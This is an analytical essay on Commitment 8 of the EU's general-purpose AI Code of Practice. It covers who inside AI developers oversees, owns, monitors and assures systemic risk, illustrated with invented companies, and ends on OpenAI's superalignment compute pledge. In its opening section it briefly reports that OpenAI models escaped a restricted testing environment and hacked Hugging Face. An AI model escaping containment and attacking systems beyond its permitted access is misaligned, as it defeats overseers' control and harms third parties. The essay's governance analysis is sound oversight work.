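# Who answers for systemic risk inside AI developers: the EU Code of Practice on oversight, resources and risk culture

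## The AI Act, the Code of Practice and the terms of risk governance

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter (hereafter the Code) deals with the most serious risks from the most capable models. Under its Commitment 8, a company that has signed the Code and relies on it (a Signatory) promises to say who at each level of the organisation is responsible for those risks, to give these people adequate resources, and to promote a healthy risk culture.

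Such a promise matters because a developer can run careful tests and still release a dangerous model if the people who read the results cannot delay a launch, or if the people who could delay it never see the results. It is harder to say whether EU law can make a company fix this, because the Code rests on a statute that has very little to do with company structure.

### Which models, and which duties

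The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, puts extra duties on the providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A provider is a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market, wherever it is based.

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. The European Commission describes systemic risks more simply as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. The Code requires every Signatory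 to assess four systemic risks, whatever other risks it identifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

A model can enter the category in two ways under Article 51, which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces. Either technical tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. In practice, classification depends largely on the amount of computation used in training, because the law presumes high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ floating point operations, the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. A chip that did 10¹⁵ of them a second would need over 300 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips, running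 perfectly, would need about twelve days. The Commission can change the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve, according to the copy of the article posted by DATUREX, a German data protection firm.

Article 55(1) then sets four duties for these providers. The wording is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a copy of the legal text:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
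- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, that may stem from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
- track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, without undue delay;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

The second duty's reference to "developing" a model raises the question of whether the Act covers risks that arise before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times report that it is unclear whether the AI Office can act on the breach, because the Act exempts most tests that a company runs before it releases a model. The exemption comes from the definition of a general-purpose model,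 which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Once a model is on the market, however, the second duty also covers risks from its development. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) has Signatories manage risk throughout the model's life, including before release, when outsiders see least and a company's own staff are best placed to notice trouble.

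### What signing the Code does

Providers do not have to sign the Code of Practice. Under Article 55(2), they can show compliance with the four duties in three ways. A provider can rely on an approved code of practice until European standards bodies produce a harmonised standard. A provider that follows the harmonised standard is presumed to conform, which shifts the burden of proof to anyone who claims it has broken the law. A provider that takes neither route must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

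The Code gives weaker protection than a standard would. Its opening objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance (Samwald et al.). Signatories mostly gain predictability. The Commission says in its July 2025 guidelines that it will focus on whether Signatories keep to the Code, and that other providers may face more requests for information and model access because it knows less about how they work.

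Signing also makes a company's internal governance visible to the regulator. Each Signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework that sets out how it assesses and reduces systemic risk. The Code of Practice requires the Framework to describe how the company allocates responsibility under Commitment 8. The company must confirm the Framework at least two weeks before it places the model on the market, and must give an unredacted copy to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers, within five business days of doing so. At least once a year after that, the company must assess whether the Framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, listing any departures and the reasons for them. If a company names a responsible executive but then bypasses that person, an honest assessment should record this.

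### The legal basis of Commitment 8

The Code cites Article 55(1) and recital 114 in support of Commitment 8. None of the four duties in Article 55(1) refers to a board, a risk officer or an auditor. The recital does mention governance, but only as an example. In the official text on the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, providers should continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks, for example through "risk-management policies, such as accountability and governance processes". A recital also explains a law without creating obligations of its own.

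Critics can therefore argue that the Code asks for more than the legislators did. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, made this complaint about the Code in general in July 2025, when he announced that Meta would not sign it and wrote that it contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He did not single out Commitment 8, but the complaint is easy to apply to it. The best evidence comes from the Act itself. Article 17 expressly requires providers of high-risk AI systems (those used in hiring or medical devices, for instance) to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff. The legislators therefore knew how to write such a rule but did not include one in Article 55.

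The reply starts from the second duty, because a company cannot continuously assess and mitigate a risk unless somebody has the job of doing it. The duty therefore implies some allocation of responsibility, and recital 114 confirms that the legislators had this in mind. Under Article 56, codes of practice should also cover the measures and procedures for managing systemic risk, which is broader than repeating Article 55. The Code is also voluntary, so a provider that dislikes its structure can propose another.

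That last point is weaker than it looks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects them to sign the Code or comply with its three chapters "another way". If that is right, the chapters are a standard even for companies that refused them. Still, the two sides are closer than the rhetoric suggests. The Act very probably requires a working allocation of responsibility, but it does not require the one in the Code. A non-signatory could defend a different structure, but would struggle to defend having none. The Commission can fine providers for breaching the Act, not the Code, although Article 101 requires it to take a provider's commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount.

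### Signatories and enforcement

About two dozen companies were on the Commission's list of signatories at the start of August 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Aleph Alpha and Cohere signed the whole Code of Practice. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it accepted Commitment 8 but has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, were on the list. Commitment 8 is relevant to only some of the signatories, because the Safety and Security chapter covers only providers of models with systemic risk and many of the smaller firms have no such models.

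The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Older models have until August 2027 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models and order changes, and its spokesman said in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a provider can be fined just for refusing an information request (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner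 in charge, said the requests cover protection against theft of the model, access for outside evaluators, what companies do with outside safety recommendations, and monitoring after release (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not list how companies allocate responsibility internally. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about that summer's hacking incidents after the AI Office judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny (*EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. Its safety unit had 36 people in July by one count (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), though Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament that there were over 40 (Pisonero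 Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Commission expects about 40 more posts during 2027, shared between that unit and the one for regulation and compliance (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*).

A team of that size cannot sit in on launch decisions at every provider, so it has to rely a good deal on the companies' internal processes. The Code describes these processes in terms borrowed largely from banking and auditing.

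### The terms, in a company of 150 people

Tern is an invented company with 150 staff and one model above the training threshold. Its board consists of the chief executive and four outside directors. The chief executive runs the company day to day with a head of research, a head of product and a chief risk officer.

In EU financial law, a *management body* is the body or bodies that set a company's direction and oversee the people who carry it out. Tern's outside directors are the management body in its *supervisory function*. They question the managers, approve or reject their plans, and can replace the chief executive. The senior managers are the management body in its *executive function*. German company law puts the two groups on separate boards, while American companies usually have a single board that includes the chief executive. The law is written in terms of functions so that it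 covers both arrangements. Tern has a single board, so its chief executive leads the managers and also sits with the directors who oversee them. When a company says that "the board" oversees risk, that board may therefore include the chief executive.

The *three lines model* divides the work below the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, promotes the model and called it the three lines of defence until 2020. Suppose Tern plans a release in three weeks, and tests show the new model is much better than the last at finding security flaws in software. The heads of research and product are the first line. They run the activity that creates the risk, so they have to manage it by adding safeguards or postponing the release. The chief risk officer is the second line, and both helps and checks the first. Here the officer discovers that the testers used a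 version of the model trained to refuse hacking requests. The results therefore understate what an attacker could do with the model, so the officer insists on a new test. The third line is *internal audit*, a function that examines the company's governance and controls and reports to the board. Some months later, Tern's auditor reviews the records of the last four releases rather than retesting the model, finds that two went out before the risk officer had finished the review, and tells the outside directors.

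Measure 8.1 of the Code distributes four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) in much the same pattern. A company can easily adopt this pattern on paper while defeating its purpose. If Tern saves a salary by making the chief risk officer its auditor as well, that officer will be auditing their own work. If the chief executive sets the auditor's pay, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Job titles are therefore less informative than four facts about each person: what duty they hold, how independent they are of the people they check, what they can stop, and what happens when someone ignores or punishes them.

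*Assurance* is an auditor's evidence-based judgement, given to the directors, of whether the company manages its risks adequately. It concerns whether the directors should trust the process that produced a model evaluation and acted on it. People often confuse assurance with the evaluation itself, which measures what the model can do. Either an internal team or an outside firm can provide assurance. A model can still do harm after a favourable judgement, because a sound process may miss a danger that nobody yet knows how to test for.

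*Risk culture* is the set of shared habits and incentives that determine how staff notice, discuss and act on risk. People in nuclear power and aviation usually call it safety culture. Suppose an engineer at Tern sees something odd in a test log the evening before the release. Under the company's rules, she should report it. Whether she does depends on what happened to the last person who delayed a launch, whether her bonus is tied to the release date, and whether her manager treats false alarms as a nuisance or accepts them as necessary for hearing about real problems. These things can differ between two companies with identical organisation charts. Culture is also much harder to inspect than an organisation chart. A regulator can read the chart in an afternoon but has to infer the culture from evidence such as how many concerns staff raise, how long managers take to answer them, and who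 leaves afterwards.

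## The four responsibilities in Measure 8.1 and who may hold them

Measure 8.1 sets out four responsibilities for systemic risk, lists the levels of a Signatory's organisation that should share them, and describes one arrangement that meets the requirement. That description contains the strictest rules, including the only one on conflicts of interest. A Signatory can choose a different arrangement but then has to defend it.

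### Four responsibilities and five levels

The Code defines each responsibility in a sentence:

- *Oversight* means overseeing the company's processes and measures for assessing and mitigating systemic risk.
- *Ownership* means managing the risks themselves, along with those processes and the response to serious incidents.
- *Support and monitoring* means helping the people who run the processes and checking how they do it.
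- *Assurance* means telling the outside directors, or another independent body, whether the processes are adequate.

A company may add to this list but may not drop anything from it, because under the Code's glossary any list that follows the word "including" is a minimum.

The company then divides the responsibilities among five levels. These are the management body in its supervisory function (or "another suitable independent body"), the management body in its executive function, the operational teams, internal assurance providers such as an audit department, and external ones such as outside auditors. The division should be "as suitable" for the company's governance structure and complexity, and both kinds of assurance provider are included only "if available". This part of the measure doesn't tie any responsibility to a particular level, so on its wording alone, a company could give monitoring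 to an operational team.

The phrase about another independent body allows for developers whose most important overseers sit outside the board, for example in a trust or a foundation. It is unclear how independent these overseers must be. The glossary defines only "independent external" people, who have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A safety council whose members the chief executive picks and pays would fail that test, but the test does not formally apply because Measure 8.1 says only "independent".

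### The arrangement that counts as enough

The final part of Measure 8.1 sets four specific conditions. A company that meets all of them, "as appropriate for the systemic risks" of its models, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. Three of the four are lighter for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-caps, the next size up.

| Responsibility | Who holds it | SMEs and small mid-caps |
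|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | Primarily one member of the management body in its supervisory function |
| Ownership | Executives who also run the activities that may create the risk, such as the heads of research and product, and who assign parts of it to operational managers | No lighter rule |
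| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run those activities | At least one executive |
| Assurance | A relevant party, such as a head of internal audit or a sub-committee, with support from internal audit or an equivalent, and from outside assurance as appropriate | The management body in its supervisory function periodically assesses the processes itself, for example by approving the assessment of the Framework |

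This presumption covers only Measure 8.1, so the AI Office could accept a company's chart and still find that the company had failed to mitigate a risk. The presumption also does not carry over to the AI Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity under the Act. A company that misses one of the four conditions has not automatically broken its commitment, but it then has to show that it meets the general wording by having defined the responsibilities clearly and divided them suitably.

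The Code defines a management body as an organ that a company appoints under national law, yet one of its examples of a monitoring executive is a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework", and vice presidents rarely belong to such an organ. In a German stock corporation, for example, the organ would be the executive board, which has perhaps five or six members. Listing a vice president makes sense only if "management body in its executive function" refers more loosely to senior managers, which is probably what the drafters meant.

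### A company of 2,000 and a company of 150

Gannet is an invented developer with 2,000 staff and three models above the training threshold. Its board has nine members, eight of them outside directors. Gannet wants the benefit of the presumption, so it fills all four roles. Three outside directors form a risk committee, which reads test results and incident reports every month and questions the executives about them. The head of research owns the risks that arise while a model is in training or in use inside the company, and the head of product owns the risks that arise from release. Both delegate to managers, one responsible for risks from biological weapons, another for risks from cyberattacks and a third for the response to incidents. The chief risk officer has a staff of forty, who take no orders from research or product. A head of internal audit has six auditors, brings in an outside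 firm once a year, and tells the risk committee whether the arrangement works.

Gannet's risk officer has a larger job than "monitoring" implies. The presumption includes "conducting risk assessments" in this role, so the officer's forty staff produce the assessments and check how the rest of the company uses them. This keeps the work away from people who want to launch, but nobody outside the officer's department checks the quality of the assessments until internal audit does. A weak audit function therefore does more harm at Gannet than it would at a company where research did the testing and the risk officer reviewed it.

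Suppose the officer's team finds, nine days before a launch, that users can easily get round the new model's safeguards against hacking requests. The officer wants a month to fix them, and the head of product thinks a week is enough. Under the Code, Gannet must determine whether the risk is acceptable before placing the model on the market. If it is not, Gannet must add safeguards and assess the risk again. Measure 8.1 does not specify who decides whether the risk is acceptable. Since the owners manage the assessment and mitigation processes, the obvious default is the head of product, whose launch it is. Gannet could write a better rule into its Framework, such as sending these disagreements to the risk committee and holding the launch until the committee has met, but the presumption does not require one.

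Tern has 150 staff, so it can use the lighter track if it also meets a financial test. One of its four outside directors takes on oversight. The heads of research and product own the risks, as they do at Gannet, and the chief risk officer supports and monitors them. Tern does not need an auditor. Its outside directors can instead read the yearly assessment of its Framework, ask questions, and approve it or send it back.

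That saves Tern some money, but the auditor found the two premature releases. Without an auditor, the directors would rely on the yearly assessment to list such departures, and the people compiling the list would include, or work for, the people who departed from the Framework. A director who took the job seriously would ask the risk officer directly about departures, with no other managers present.

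It is less clear whether Tern could save another salary by giving the monitoring to its head of research. The presumption rules this out for larger companies, but for small ones it only calls for at least one executive with the task of supporting and monitoring. If that executive were still barred from running research, the separate sentence for small companies would change almost nothing, since larger companies also need only one such executive. So the sentence probably lifts the ban. But under recital (i) of the Code, Signatories are to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and having a head of research monitor their own work does little for that aim. A cautious small company would give the task to its finance chief or lawyer.

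Size is also an odd basis for relief. Under the usual EU definitions, an SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. For a small mid-cap, the limits are 750 staff, €150 million and €129 million. Because a company has to meet only one of the two financial limits, a start-up with 200 staff, hardly any revenue and €2 billion of venture capital would qualify as an SME unless a larger company controlled it. It could spend most of that money on a single training run. In a bank, a small staff and low turnover usually mean that less can go wrong, but an AI developer can have both and still train one of the world's most capable models. The AI Office has one way to respond under the Code, because the presumption holds only "as appropriate for the systemic risks", and that condition applies to small companies too.

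### Two allocations that fail

Suppose Gannet's chief risk officer resigns and the chief executive gives the title to the head of research, who understands the models better than anyone. The head of research would then decide how fast to train the next model and also assess whether it is too dangerous. This fails the condition on support and monitoring, because the monitoring executive "must not also be responsible" for core business activities that may produce systemic risk. Expertise is a good reason for the appointment, and Gannet could cite it under the measure's general wording. But Gannet would struggle to make that case, because the head of research could provide the same expertise by advising an independent officer.

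The other failure, which looks much more responsible, is to make someone accountable for risk they cannot control. Suppose Gannet appoints a well-known safety researcher as head of safety, announces that this person is "accountable for all systemic risk", and removes risk from the job descriptions of the heads of research and product. The presumption is that the executives who run the activities that create the risk should own it, and the head of safety runs none of them. The head of safety cannot postpone a training run or hold back a product, and so would be blamed for harm they could not have prevented. The heads of research and product can do these things, but they no longer have any duty to consider systemic risk.

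Gannet's chief executive could not be the monitoring executive either, because a chief executive is also responsible for research and product. A harder case is a safety researcher who leads a team that trains models to follow instructions. The work reduces some risks, but it also makes the models more useful and is part of nearly every commercial release. Whether it counts as a core business activity that may produce systemic risk depends on more than the researcher's job title, such as whether the team's deadlines are set by the launch schedule.

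### What the monitoring executive can stop

The rule against running research or product deals with one kind of dependence. It does not say who appoints the risk officer, who sets the officer's pay or who can dismiss the officer. It gives the officer no right to speak to the board and no power to delay anything. If Gannet's chief executive dismissed the risk officer on the morning of the disputed launch and promoted a more accommodating deputy by noon, the company would still meet the presumption's conditions on paper by the afternoon. (EU banking law, by contrast, does not let a bank remove its head of risk without prior approval from the directors who supervise management.)

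Measure 8.3 helps a little by mentioning "sufficient independence" for staff who assess risk, but only as an example of what indicates a healthy risk culture. Its example on retaliation concerns people who publish information or give it to the authorities, so it would not clearly cover an officer who lost the job for saying no in a meeting.

The head of internal audit is in a similar position, but a worse one in one respect. The presumption does not forbid the auditor from holding another job, so on a literal reading Gannet could make its risk officer the head of audit as well. The best argument against this is that the assurance condition requires that the company's internal assurance activities "are appropriate", and it is hard to call assurance appropriate when the person providing it is judging their own work.

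There is a decent case for not giving the risk officer a veto. Someone who can block any launch soon becomes the person who must approve every launch, and the heads of research and product can then leave risk to the officer. The officer would also be taking part in the decisions the role exists to check. These are the standard reasons why the three lines model leaves decisions with the people who run the business. These reasons are weaker for AI models than for loans, because a bank can sell a bad loan or write it off, while a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which anyone can use to run a copy) cannot take them back.

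These arguments concern a veto, and they do not explain why the officer has no protection from dismissal and no guaranteed route to the directors. A power to delay a launch until the risk committee has heard both sides would not change who makes the decision. It would only ensure that the directors knew both sides' arguments when they made it. Oversight is the only independent role with real power, because company law generally lets a board instruct or replace the executives. But the directors can use this power in time only if somebody tells them about a dispute.

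### Whether a company can do without internal audit

The list of five levels includes internal audit only "if available", but under the presumption, the person in charge of assurance should have the support of "an internal audit function, or equivalent". If the AI Office objected to a company having no auditors, each side could quote the text in its support.

The two can be reconciled. "If available" describes where a company may place the responsibilities, and allows for companies with no audit department. Every Signatory must still allocate all four responsibilities, including assurance, so one without auditors must find somebody else to provide it, such as a sub-committee of the board. A company that wants the presumption must do more, and gets more certainty in return. The presumption's wording leaves some doubt over whether "as appropriate" qualifies only external assurance or internal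 audit too. The definition of assurance earlier in the measure suggests the narrower reading, since it refers to "internal and, as appropriate, external assurance". On that reading, a larger company that wants the presumption always needs internal audit or something equivalent, and has discretion only over outside auditors.

A company like Gannet would have a weak case for calling audit unavailable because it had never hired an auditor, although the literal wording permits this. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), which aims to inform guidance on Commitment 8, lists outsourcing the whole function as an option, so a company that can afford to do so can hardly claim it had no access to audit.

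### What "as appropriate" leaves to the company

Measure 8.1 uses "suitable" or "appropriate" in almost every paragraph. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A company therefore cannot call an arrangement appropriate because it is cheap or because the founders prefer it. The definition can also make the requirements stricter. If Gannet's next model could help somebody build a biological weapon, outside assurance might become necessary for Gannet even though the text does not require it of everyone.

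The glossary defines best practice as what providers of these models *accept* as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and there are only a handful of such providers. If none of them lets its risk officer delay a launch, best practice will not include that power. The law firm Paul, Weiss suggests in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the Commission may be hoping the market will produce a consensus. Companies racing each other to release models could agree on quite a low standard.

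Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, makes a broader version of this complaint. She argues that the AI Office is enforcing the rules using definitions that still come partly from the providers, and that companies take positions on what "safe" means and when to stop testing without having to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them. Her point applies less fully to Signatories, because Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation, and of why they rely on a particular best practice or a more innovative alternative, so that they can give the AI Office evidence on request. The AI Office can therefore ask Gannet why it thinks its risk officer needs no access to the board, but it has to know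 to ask, and the public does not get the answer.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' published policies on criteria that include an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function involved in AI governance and a board committee that oversees decisions about risk. These are close to the roles in Measure 8.1, and the criteria do not depend on what the companies have agreed among themselves. The AI Office could also use such criteria to decide what is appropriate, though nothing obliges it to.

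### What goes into the Framework

Under Measure 1.1, a company has to describe in its Framework how it allocates responsibilities, but it doesn't have to justify the allocation. It has to both describe and justify some other parts of the Framework, such as its criteria for accepting a risk and the points at which it runs extra tests. Gannet can therefore state that its risk officer reports to the chief executive without explaining why it chose this over having the officer report to the risk committee.

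Changes are easier to follow because each time a company updates its Framework, it must include a changelog that describes how and why. If Gannet abolished the post of chief risk officer, the AI Office should soon receive the new text and the reason. But the Framework might not change at all if Gannet only replaced the person in the post, since it can name the role without naming who holds it. The public would learn even less, because companies publish only a summarised version of their Frameworks, and only insofar as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

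### The Commission's study of October 2026

Gaps and ambiguities like these are presumably why the Commission returned to the text a year after signing began. On 28 October 2026 the EU's Publications Office released the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026; catalogue number KK-01-26-176-EN-N). The catalogue names no individual authors, only the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, which includes the AI Office. The study examines how to interpret Commitment 8 and what providers should prioritise when implementing it. It covers all three measures but concentrates on Measure 8.1, on the ground that this measure most needs clarification.

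The study starts with a legal analysis that uses the three usual methods of interpretation in EU law: the ordinary meaning of the words, their place in the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also applies two general principles. Proportionality means that a rule should not burden companies more than its aim requires, and *effet utile*, or practical effectiveness, means that a reader should prefer the interpretation under which a provision achieves something. The study then describes how the three measures reflect best practices in other safety-critical industries. It ends with recommendations based on the legal analysis and these comparisons, with implementation priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1 only.

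These principles can conflict. Proportionality favours letting Tern's head of research also be its monitor, because the company is small and would otherwise have to free up or hire another executive. *Effet utile* could support lifting the ban, because the sentence on small companies would otherwise be nearly redundant, or keeping it, because monitoring would otherwise be nearly pointless. Whoever applies the principle must therefore decide which provision most needs to have an effect.

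The study is not binding. It neither amends the Code nor is a decision addressed to a provider, and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word on what the AI Act means. It may still matter a good deal in practice. Under recital (i), Signatories accept that the Code is to be read in accordance with "any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". A company could fairly object that the study is research rather than guidance, and that its subject is the Code rather than the Act. But the department that supervises these companies has published a checklist for this measure, and its staff will probably have it at hand when they read a Framework. A company that follows the checklist will have a good answer if the AI Office later criticises its structure, and should expect questions if it departs from it.

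### How one role became four

The division into four responsibilities took shape during the drafting. The AI Office chose independent experts to chair four working groups, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which Schaake, Nuria Oliver, Yoshua Bengio and the other chairs presented that November, titled the corresponding measure "Systemic risk ownership". The chairs then received 354 responses to a survey on the draft. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which followed in December, renamed the measure "Systemic risk responsibility allocation", and the final version kept that title. In the final version, ownership is one of the four responsibilities, and whistleblower protection, which had its own commitment in the second draft, is part of the measure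 on risk culture.

The change of title matters because most of Measure 8.1 is about the people who check on whoever is in charge of the risk. "Allocation" can include them, whereas "ownership" on its own refers only to the person in charge.

The form of the rules also changed. Both early drafts planned three tiers of detail, the lowest being key performance indicators (KPIs) to show whether a company was meeting the broader measures. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no KPIs, sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and warned readers not to expect KPIs in the final version. In their statement on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs said they had focused on simplifying the text and adding essential details. The presumption in Measure 8.1 partly serves the purpose of KPIs. It names committees and job titles, so it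 is specific enough to check, but a company can choose not to meet it.

By then the drafters were under pressure from both sides. After the second draft, Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025) wrote in *The AI Act's GPAI Code* that conflicting interests and growing political pressure were overshadowing the debate. Most of the public argument was about the Code as a whole, but it also applies fairly easily to how the Code assigns responsibilities.

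Very little of Measure 8.1 is compulsory. A company can use a body outside its board, claim the lighter track if it is small, or ignore the presumption and defend a different arrangement. That is a reply to anyone who objects that the measure is too prescriptive and imposes a bank's organisation chart on research companies, where the same people often build the models and understand their dangers. The Commission also had a more political reply. When the final text appeared, Henna Virkkunen said that AI stakeholders had co-designed the Code and that it was "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Leading developers had also already adopted some safety and security commitments and practices voluntarily, and *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues,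 2025) compares these with the measures in the third draft.

Virkkunen's remark would not reassure people who think the Code is too loose. IAPP also reported that members of the European Parliament complained that late changes had removed parts of the text and weakened its provisions on risk. Paul, Weiss likewise found that the final version had lost detail on what companies should put in their risk frameworks and relied more on general principles. Measure 8.1 is a partial exception because it still specifies which executives should own a risk and which should not monitor it.

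The second complaint is the stronger one, and the code's own first draft contains the best argument for it. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included the principle that the detailed rules should be "robust to circumvention". The presumption falls short of that, because Gannet can meet its condition on the same day that it dismisses its risk officer for objecting to a launch. One more sentence in the presumption, on who may remove the officer, would have closed much of the gap. The companies might not have accepted that sentence, since the code was voluntary and Meta refused to sign even the version without it.

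## Resources, risk culture and non-retaliation in Measures 8.2 and 8.3

Gannet's risk officer would need staff, data and computing power to find out whether a model is dangerous, even if nobody could dismiss them. Measure 8.2 covers these resources, and Measure 8.3 covers the habits and incentives that affect whether people use them well. Neither has a presumption like the one in Measure 8.1, and the European Commission's study of October 2026 contains no checklist for either, so companies have to work out for themselves what is enough.

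### What counts as adequate resources

Under Measure 8.2, a Signatory ensures that its management bodies "oversee the allocation of resources" to the people with responsibilities under Measure 8.1. The resources must be appropriate for the systemic risks of the Signatory's models. Samwald and colleagues list four kinds that the allocation "will include": people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. A company therefore cannot substitute a large budget for access to test results.

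On its own, this is only a duty to oversee. Gannet's directors could approve a budget that was far too small and still say they had overseen it. But Signatories also promise in Commitment 8 itself to allocate appropriate resources, so the amount matters too. In one respect the final text is stricter than the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which let companies scale resources to their organisational complexity and governance structure as well as to the risks. Measure 8.2 mentions only the risks and has no lighter rule for small companies. If Tern's model is as dangerous as Gannet's, Tern needs tests that are just as good, even if its structure is simpler.

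Appendix 3.4 sets the most concrete standard for resources, covering the teams that test models. It appears in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online copy of the text by one of the vice-chairs who drafted it. Testers must get suitable access to the model, including, as appropriate, its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must have enough time, and the appendix describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. They also need enough computing power to run long tests and repeat them, and enough engineers to find the bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is.

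The Code has no equivalent for the risk officer, the auditor or the directors. What happened to their requests is a better guide to whether they have enough than the size of their budgets. Forty staff may be plenty for three similar models but far too few for three new ones launching in the same quarter. More useful records would cover what the risk officer asked for, what arrived and when, how long posts stayed vacant, and which tests the team cut short. If the team ran out of chips or time for a planned test and the launch went ahead anyway, that is strong evidence that the allocation was inadequate.

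A company's Framework does not have to describe the resources it allocates under Measure 8.2, so the AI Office would have to ask for records of them. Refusing testers more chips before a launch is arguably one of the key decisions that companies must keep track of under Measure 10.1.

### Why computing power is on the list

A sufficient budget does not guarantee computing power for safety tests. The chips that run the tests can also train the next model or serve paying customers, so the heads of research and product will notice every hour spent on testing. If one of them controls the queue for the chips, money in the risk officer's budget does not help much. Renting chips elsewhere is awkward too, because the testers would have to move an unreleased model outside the systems that protect it from theft.

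The amount of computing power also affects what a test finds. If a model breaks into a certain kind of computer system in 2% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. A team that has enough computing power for ten attempts has an 18% chance of seeing the model succeed, while an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has an 87% chance of getting in. The team could honestly report that the model failed every time. This is one reason Appendix 3.2 requires testers to match the relevant attackers' ability to get the most out of a model.

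### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety in July 2023, two years before the Code. It set up a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this effort.

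Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never came close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. That summer Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company, and OpenAI told US senators that it had always meant this. This is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which presented the team's work as an addition to OpenAI's existing safety work.

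Most of the sources for the *Fortune* report were anonymous, and OpenAI did not publish figures to settle the matter. But Leike, who was in a position to know, complained on the record. It seems very likely that the team got much less than most readers of the announcement would have expected, but it is less clear that OpenAI broke the pledge on every reading of it. A fifth of the chips OpenAI had in 2023, available for all four years, is four times as much computing as a fifth of one year's computing spread over four years. The words "to date" also fixed the amount, so its share of the total would shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 total would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

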